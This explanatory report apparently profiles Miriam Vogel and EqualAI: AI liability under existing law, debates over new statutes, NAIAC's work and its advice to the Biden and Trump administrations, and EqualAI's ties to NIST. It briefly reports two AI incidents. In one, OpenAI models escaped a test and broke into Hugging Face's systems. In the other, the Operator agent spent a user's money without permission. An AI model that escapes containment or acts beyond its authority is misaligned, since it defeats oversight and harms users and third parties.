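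State and local laws fill some of these gaps. New York City has required annual bias tests of automated hiring tools since July 2023, and many states have their own discrimination laws. Vogel and colleagues are therefore right that existing law applies to the hiring tool, but a company's legal risk now depends far more on where it operates and who can afford to sue it.

### How Vogel has developed the argument since 2025

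Vogel still expects lawsuits to multiply. In a September 2025 interview with Tech Brew, *This AI safety leader says it’s a mistake to think of AI*, she called a significant increase in liability "a sure thing" because AI can cause serious harm and the companies involved are wealthy. She said a company may need 18 months to two years to build a governance system, so companies that wait for courts or state legislatures to act will be too late.

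The interview coincided with *Governing the Machine* (2025), a general guide for organisations that use AI, which Vogel wrote with Ray Eitel-Porter and Paul Dongha. Three of its chapters cover existing law. The book also sorts people's fears about AI into nine categories, including privacy, job losses and environmental damage, and lists questions to ask vendors. At the Council on Foreign Relations panel, Vogel advised companies to be most suspicious of the most ambitious claims, such as a promise that a tool is free of bias.

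She also cited a survey by the employment law firm Littler, in which about 82% of personnel chiefs said their company used AI in personnel systems, but only 48% of general counsels, the companies' top lawyers, knew about it. This gap helps explain why companies are caught unprepared, since lawyers can't check a hiring tool for disparate impact if they don't know the company has one.

By July 2026, Vogel was placing more emphasis on the responsibility of deployers, the companies that use AI systems. OpenAI's models had just escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In Fox Business' *AI innovation is outpacing governance, leaving companies exposed, EqualAI warns*, she agreed that this incident was a developer's problem, but said that much of the harm from AI would occur at deployers, in fields such as healthcare and finance. She said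 courts increasingly hold deployers liable, and liability often falls on "the person who had the last touch" on the system. In a white paper on governance published that week, EqualAI advises companies to find out what AI they use, turn their principles into working procedures and teach their staff about AI, in addition to the senior accountability and regular testing that Vogel had long recommended.

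The claim about courts goes further than the evidence. Fox Business cites no case to support it. The 2024 article cites two in which courts sided with people harmed by algorithms that public bodies had obtained from private companies. West Virginia used one to cut Medicaid benefits, and Houston's school district used another to rate teachers whom it then dismissed. Both cases were based on the constitutional right to due process, which binds governments but not private employers or banks. Mobley sued the vendor, not the employers, and the Florida case is against the chatbot's developer.

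Deployers may be liable as well as developers. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes how responsibility for an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, could be divided among the model's maker, a cloud provider, the company that customised the agent and the person who gave it the task. EqualAI's practical advice still holds for most companies, since even a deployer that is only partly liable needs to know what it is using.

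### Does AI need new statutes?

The case for new statutes is strongest where people have rights they can't use. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, makes this point in *Liability Rules and Standards*. People harmed by AI might not sue because they lack the information to link the harm to the system, and disclosure requirements could help them. Existing law mostly gives them that information only after they sue.

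A statute can also change who has to prove what. Vogel and colleagues describe a European Commission proposal under which courts would have presumed, in some circumstances, that a company's breach of its duties caused the AI's harmful output. Victims could also have obtained evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, but it shows how a legislature could address two of the problems that Vogel and colleagues identify in American tort law.

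Legislation can also set duties before anyone gets hurt. OpenAI faces 38 federal lawsuits over its failure to warn Canadian police about a ChatGPT user who later killed eight people, according to CIVICUS Lens' *AI Governance* (2026). Courts will have to decide whether it had a duty to warn them. A law could have specified in advance when every developer must call the police. The Hugging Face incident prompted the law professor David Hoffman to make a similar argument, that voluntary self-regulation is not enough and tests of the most advanced models need outside oversight, according to Cahoon and Sparacino's summary in *AI Governance* (2026).

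The best argument against new statutes is that general laws continue to apply as technology changes. Title VII predates hiring algorithms but still covers them, while a law that defines AI by today's technology might soon miss important systems. Vogel told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that AI policy had changed with every revision of her book, but the baseline of contract, tort and product liability had not. Courts can also consider the facts of an actual injury, whereas legislators have to guess which harms will occur. A new law could leave victims worse off if it replaced their existing right to sue with a weaker remedy, or shielded companies from liability for completing the right paperwork.

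There is also no consensus on what a liability statute should contain. According to Axios, a central dispute is whether companies should pay for any harm their agents cause or only for harm that reasonable precautions would have prevented. The first rule gives victims more certainty, but it could make a small company liable for a flaw in a model it could not inspect. *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, treats ordinary liability as one of three possible approaches to harm by AI agents. One of its examples is OpenAI's Operator, an agent that reportedly spent a user's money without permission.

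These arguments support narrow statutes rather than a complete new liability code. Courts can apply existing standards of discrimination and negligence to AI, but they can't easily require a company to tell every job applicant that software screened them, or to keep test records in case someone sues. Vogel's 2021 request for auditable AI was one of these narrower proposals.

### Named bills and preemption

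Vogel and colleagues describe more than a dozen federal proposals, including the Algorithmic Accountability Act and a plan by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley to license AI through an independent body. They call several of the bills notable but do not recommend that Congress pass any of them. They took the number of proposals and their bipartisan support as a sign that Congress intended to regulate AI more firmly than it had social media or privacy. One bill they mention, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, has become law. It covers intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes, and is much narrower than the general AI bills they describe.

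Vogel has been more specific about which subjects need action than about particular bills. When an audience member at the Council on Foreign Relations asked where existing law would fall short, she named two areas for national action. One was common definitions and best practices, since companies do not share a definition of an AI "incident" or know which official to report one to. The other was a national effort to teach people about AI, including finding out which skills employers should teach and which training programmes succeed.

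On preemption, the article mentions a 2022 privacy bill that would have overridden many state laws, and calls its approach "novel" without approving or criticising it. At the panel, someone asked about investors and about a draft executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Vogel answered only the part about investors. President Trump signed a version of the order that December. Vogel wants national definitions, but that doesn't show whether she supports preemption, because Congress could define an AI incident nationally and still let states add their own duties.

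Vogel's July 2026 remarks to Fox Business also leave unclear whether EqualAI supports or opposes the FRONTIER Act or similar bills to regulate the most advanced models. She called for "stronger expectations" after the Hugging Face incident, but the Fox Business report mentions no legislation.

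## How has Vogel worked with the White House and NIST?

Vogel's most important official role was first chair of NAIAC, starting in April 2022. While she was chair, the committee produced a long first report, 19 shorter sets of recommendations and a list of ten priorities for President Trump. She no longer chairs it, and in July 2026 it had no meetings scheduled. EqualAI itself has also dealt with NIST and the White House, usually as one of many organisations.

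### How NAIAC works

Congress set up NAIAC through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which coordinates federal AI research and policy. According to the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, the commerce secretary appoints the members, who must represent universities, companies, civil society groups and federal laboratories. They advise the president and the National AI Initiative Office, a White House unit, on 13 subjects, including US competitiveness, AI's effect on workers, progress towards artificial general intelligence, and who is responsible when an AI system breaks existing law. NAIAC must report to the president and Congress at least once every three years, but its advice is not binding.

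The act became law as part of the annual defence bill, which Trump vetoed in December 2020. The House overrode the veto on December 28, according to the Social Security Administration's *The National Defense Authorization Act for FY 2021 Becomes Law* (2021). The Senate followed on January 1, 2021, by 81 votes to 13, according to the Congressional Record's *William M. (Mac) Thornberry National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021* (2021). FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump* and Nextgov/FCW's *AI advisory committee has voted to finalize transition recommendations* both wrongly state that Trump signed the act. NAIAC made the same mistake in a January 2025 draft report, which dates the signing to December 20, 2019. The committee probably confused the bill with the previous year's, which Trump did sign on that date.

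The Commerce Department named the first 27 members of the National AI Advisory Committee in April 2022, with Vogel as chair and James Manyika of Google as vice chair. The list in NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee* includes 12 people from technology companies, among them Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic. Seven came from universities, and the rest from nonprofits, a trade association and the AFL-CIO, a federation of unions. AWS and SAS, both listed on EqualAI's membership page, each had a seat. Workday, the software company that Derek Mobley sued in February 2023, also had one.

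Vogel told Tech Brew that Congress had been wise to require this mix, because anything the committee approved already had support from industry, academia and civil society. But the committee would have struggled to approve a proposal that the companies strongly opposed.

The chair's one specific task under the statute is to set up a subcommittee on AI in law enforcement, whose subjects include whether police use of facial recognition needs more oversight. Otherwise, the chair mostly runs the committee and speaks for it. For the 2025 report, a working group of members wrote the draft and the full committee voted on it in public. According to Nextgov/FCW, the final version was then due to go to NIST and the commerce secretary, who would pass it to the White House.

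### From one long report to frequent short ones

The law required NAIAC's first report by January 2022, three months before the committee had any members. The committee published it in May 2023. Its recommendations included a task force to help small and medium-sized organisations adopt trustworthy AI, wider international use of the AI RMF, and an international AI research institute based in the United States.

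Vogel told Tech Brew that AI was changing too fast for annual reports, so the committee began issuing advice every few months or even monthly. NIST's *NAIAC*, an archive of the committee's work, lists 19 sets of recommendations between August 2023 and September 2024. Some are narrow enough for an official to act on directly. For example, two from February 2024 concern the public lists that federal agencies must keep of the AI they use. The committee wanted to limit the exceptions that let agencies leave out sensitive law enforcement tools and common commercial products.

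Other recommendations would have needed much more work. In November 2023 the committee recommended "adverse event reporting" for AI, a term from medicine, where doctors and drug companies report harmful side effects to a regulator. Two years later, Vogel told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that companies did not know which official to tell about an AI incident.

The committee also regularly addressed AI safety. In October 2023 it issued a statement on existential risk, the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's survival. That December, it advised on how to set up NIST's new AI Safety Institute, which would test advanced models. In May 2024 it issued findings and recommendations on AI safety, one of five sets of recommendations that month. By January 2025 it was asking the government to publish guidelines and baselines for the security of AI models and to give the institute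 more money.

### Did Biden's executive order build on NAIAC's advice?

The most direct claim that NAIAC influenced policy comes from Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee. On October 30, 2023, the day President Biden signed an executive order on AI, she described the order as "building on the recommendations of the NAIAC" in *Cantwell Applauds President Biden's Executive Order on AI* (Cantwell, 2023). She mentioned a new safety institute at the Commerce Department, support for workers, training to fight algorithmic discrimination, and action on deepfakes.

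The order and the committee's advice overlap. In the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), Biden told NIST to write a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI. NAIAC had also treated the framework as a foundation for policy and asked the government to promote it abroad. Biden and the committee both called for better worker training and American leadership in international discussions. But the order's eight broad principles cover most of AI policy, so nearly any expert committee's advice would have matched parts of it.

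Cantwell's claim about the safety institute is harder to support. NAIAC published its recommendation on institutions for safer AI in October 2023, the same month as the order, and gave its advice on the institute itself in December. The order's section on safety guidelines assigns the work to NIST and does not create an institute, though the administration announced one two days later. The order also lists the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, the AI RMF and an order on racial equity as earlier documents the administration was building on to protect civil rights, but it does not list NAIAC's report.

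Committee members may have passed ideas to officials before publishing them, which comparing the texts would not reveal, and Cantwell may have known about those conversations. But her statement was a press release praising a president of her own party, and she did not specify which recommendations she meant. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

### Conservative criticism of Vogel

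Vogel's public role also drew criticism from the right. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, wrote about an interview she gave to the European New School of Digital Studies on June 28, 2023. Conservative Daily News published the article as *Biden AI Chair Champions Regulation And Mandated Gov Intervention For 'Inclusivity'*.

In the interview, Vogel said AI could create "more opportunity, more jobs, more education, more inclusivity". She said the role of government and civil society was "to mandate what the expectations are" and that government should lead in preparing society for AI. Asked about content moderation, she said it needed "regulatory pieces, but we also need industry playing a role."

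The headline is partly fair, since Vogel used the word "mandate" and wanted the government to lead. But inclusivity was the last of four benefits she listed, and in the quoted remarks she doesn't propose any specific rule, such as a quota. The article also mentions her work on implicit bias training and NAIAC's praise for Biden's interest in ending algorithmic discrimination, but doesn't explain why acting on these concerns would do harm.

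Two years later, the federal government based policy on a related conservative objection, that efforts to make AI fairer can impose political views on it. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) describes a July 2025 order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The AI Action Plan, the administration's main AI strategy, came out the same day and recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF.

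### Ten priorities for the Trump administration

NAIAC approved its draft advice to Trump on January 28, 2025, according to MeriTalk. At the meeting, Vogel commended the administration for addressing AI so early in its term. She said many of its new staff had worked with NAIAC since the committee began. The draft cited Trump's first-term executive orders in support of its proposals. It also suggested a "GI Bill" for AI skills, named after the law that paid for veterans' education.

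The ten subjects were the workforce, AI literacy, education, science, health, government, small business and nonprofits, governance, law enforcement, and "AI for the American people", meaning uses that benefit the public but offer companies too little profit. In March, the committee voted on a final version, in which "AI governance" had become "AI standards and governance". The administration's responses to four of the proposals varied widely.

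The committee first recommended a national AI literacy campaign in November 2023. The 2025 draft proposed a White House summit, basic classes and certificates in AI, and free public materials such as websites and videos. Some of the money could come from expanding existing federal funds for digital literacy. Susan Gonzales, who led the committee's work on the subject, said the aim was "simply to raise curiosity and hopefully to lower fear".

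In April 2025 Trump created an AI Education Task Force and a Presidential AI Challenge for students and educators, which Melania Trump promoted in a video that August. These efforts are similar in spirit to what NAIAC wanted but narrower, because NAIAC also wanted to reach adults. A campaign also seems unlikely to settle the public's concerns, because people can understand the technology well and still oppose it. NAIAC held seven public listening sessions in 2023 and 2024, and Vogel recalled that some of the conversations were about whether there should be AI at all.

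NAIAC wanted Congress to authorise the AI Safety Institute and significantly increase its budget. The draft put that budget at about $10 million and contrasted it with roughly $290 billion of venture capital investment in AI over five years. Although the comparison shows how small the institute was, it doesn't establish how much money it needed, because the cost of testing models doesn't rise in step with investment in every kind of AI company.

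In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured the institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI still evaluates advanced models, with a focus on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and makes voluntary agreements with AI companies. The administration therefore kept much of the work that NAIAC wanted to expand, but NAIAC had asked for more funding, which a new name and mission do not provide. In 2024, before NAIAC wrote its draft, the House Science Committee had approved a bill to authorise a similar centre.

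NAIAC asked the Education Department to work with NIST on a "profile" of the AI RMF, a version of the framework adapted for schools. It would come with "myth-buster" guides to help teachers and families understand what AI can and can't do. The committee also suggested that schools consider language models that draw on a limited set of vetted sources instead of the whole internet.

The administration's AI Action Plan instead concentrated on removing the AI RMF's references to diversity and the other disputed subjects. NIST is now updating the framework, according to a notice on *Govern*, its online guide to the first of the framework's four functions.

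NAIAC proposed that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) ask Americans what they wanted from AI and then publish a national strategy. Of its proposals, this one looks closest to what the administration later did, since OSTP led the work on the AI Action Plan, which drew on more than 10,000 public comments. But the plan responded to an executive order that Trump had signed on January 23, five days before NAIAC approved its draft. NAIAC also wanted public support for projects that companies had little commercial reason to pursue, whereas the plan is mostly about faster innovation, more data centres and American strength abroad.

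### Does Vogel still chair the committee?

Vogel no longer chairs NAIAC. The D.C. Bar's 2025 conference biography, *Miriam Vogel*, says she "formerly served as Chair", and the 2026 Partnership on AI interview lists the position among roles she has held. Tech Brew still called her the chair in September 2025, but that was probably out of date. In the same interview, she spoke of the committee's work in the past tense.

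Her departure date is less certain. Members serve three-year terms and can serve a second at the commerce secretary's discretion, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. A first term that began in April 2022 would have ended in April 2025, a month after the vote on the final report to Trump. Most likely, her term expired and the new administration did not renew it.

NAIAC is inactive, or nearly so. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, which the agency updated on July 22, 2026, lists no upcoming meetings and names no members, so anyone who wants to know who is on the committee has to email NIST. The agency still accepts nominations and says members may have to advise on subjects from Trump's AI Action Plan. Congress exempted NAIAC from the rule that ends most federal advisory committees after two years unless the government renews them, so it can remain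 in this state indefinitely.

### EqualAI's own work with NIST and the White House

EqualAI favours common standards that companies, government and civil society develop together, and it uses NIST's framework as a starting point. Vogel has called for national definitions and told Tech Brew that including all of these groups was "the only way" to proceed with AI policy. But she doesn't think voluntary standards are enough, and in 2021 she asked for auditability to be mandatory.

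Her recorded part in developing the AI RMF is small. She moderated a panel at NIST's October 2021 workshop, 15 months before the agency released the framework, when outside groups could still affect it. But a moderator mainly directs other people's discussion, and the role doesn't show that NIST adopted anything EqualAI wanted. A web search found no written comments from EqualAI to NIST on the framework, although the agency's archives may contain some.

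EqualAI's advice to companies is easier to connect with the framework. EqualAI built a questionnaire on the AI RMF, and in its 2026 playbook it tells directors to focus on how managers identify, reduce and report AI risks. NIST similarly starts its guide to the govern function with policies for mapping, measuring and managing risks. It also tells organisations to understand and document the laws that apply to their AI, which is close to Vogel's argument about liability.

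Vogel gave Partnership on AI an example of how this can help. Before using AI widely, one company that EqualAI worked with had named a person responsible for each AI system and decided how staff should escalate problems. When a similar company had a highly publicised incident, EqualAI's client could quickly answer questions from its board, investors and regulators. Vogel did not name either company, so outsiders can't check the account. Her example shows that the client was ready to answer questions, but it doesn't show that the client's AI was safer.

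EqualAI also had some contact with the Biden White House over the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which OSTP published in October 2022. The Blueprint sets out five protections:

- safe and effective systems
- protection from algorithmic discrimination
- data privacy
- notice and explanation when an automated system is in use
- the option of a human alternative

The last two are close to what Vogel hoped for when she backed the idea before Congress in 2021. But the Blueprint was guidance and gave nobody a new right to sue. Its appendix lists EqualAI among the groups that OSTP consulted, as Conservative Daily News reported. The listing confirms that EqualAI had access to the officials, but not what it asked for or whether they agreed. NAIAC later recommended that the Trump administration's rules for federal agencies build on both the Blueprint and Trump's 2020 order on trustworthy AI.

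EqualAI's most formal link to NIST is through the agency's AI safety consortium. NIST listed EqualAI as a member in 2024. The agency has since renamed the group the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and invited new members (Edwards, 2026, *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*). It is unclear whether EqualAI is still a member.
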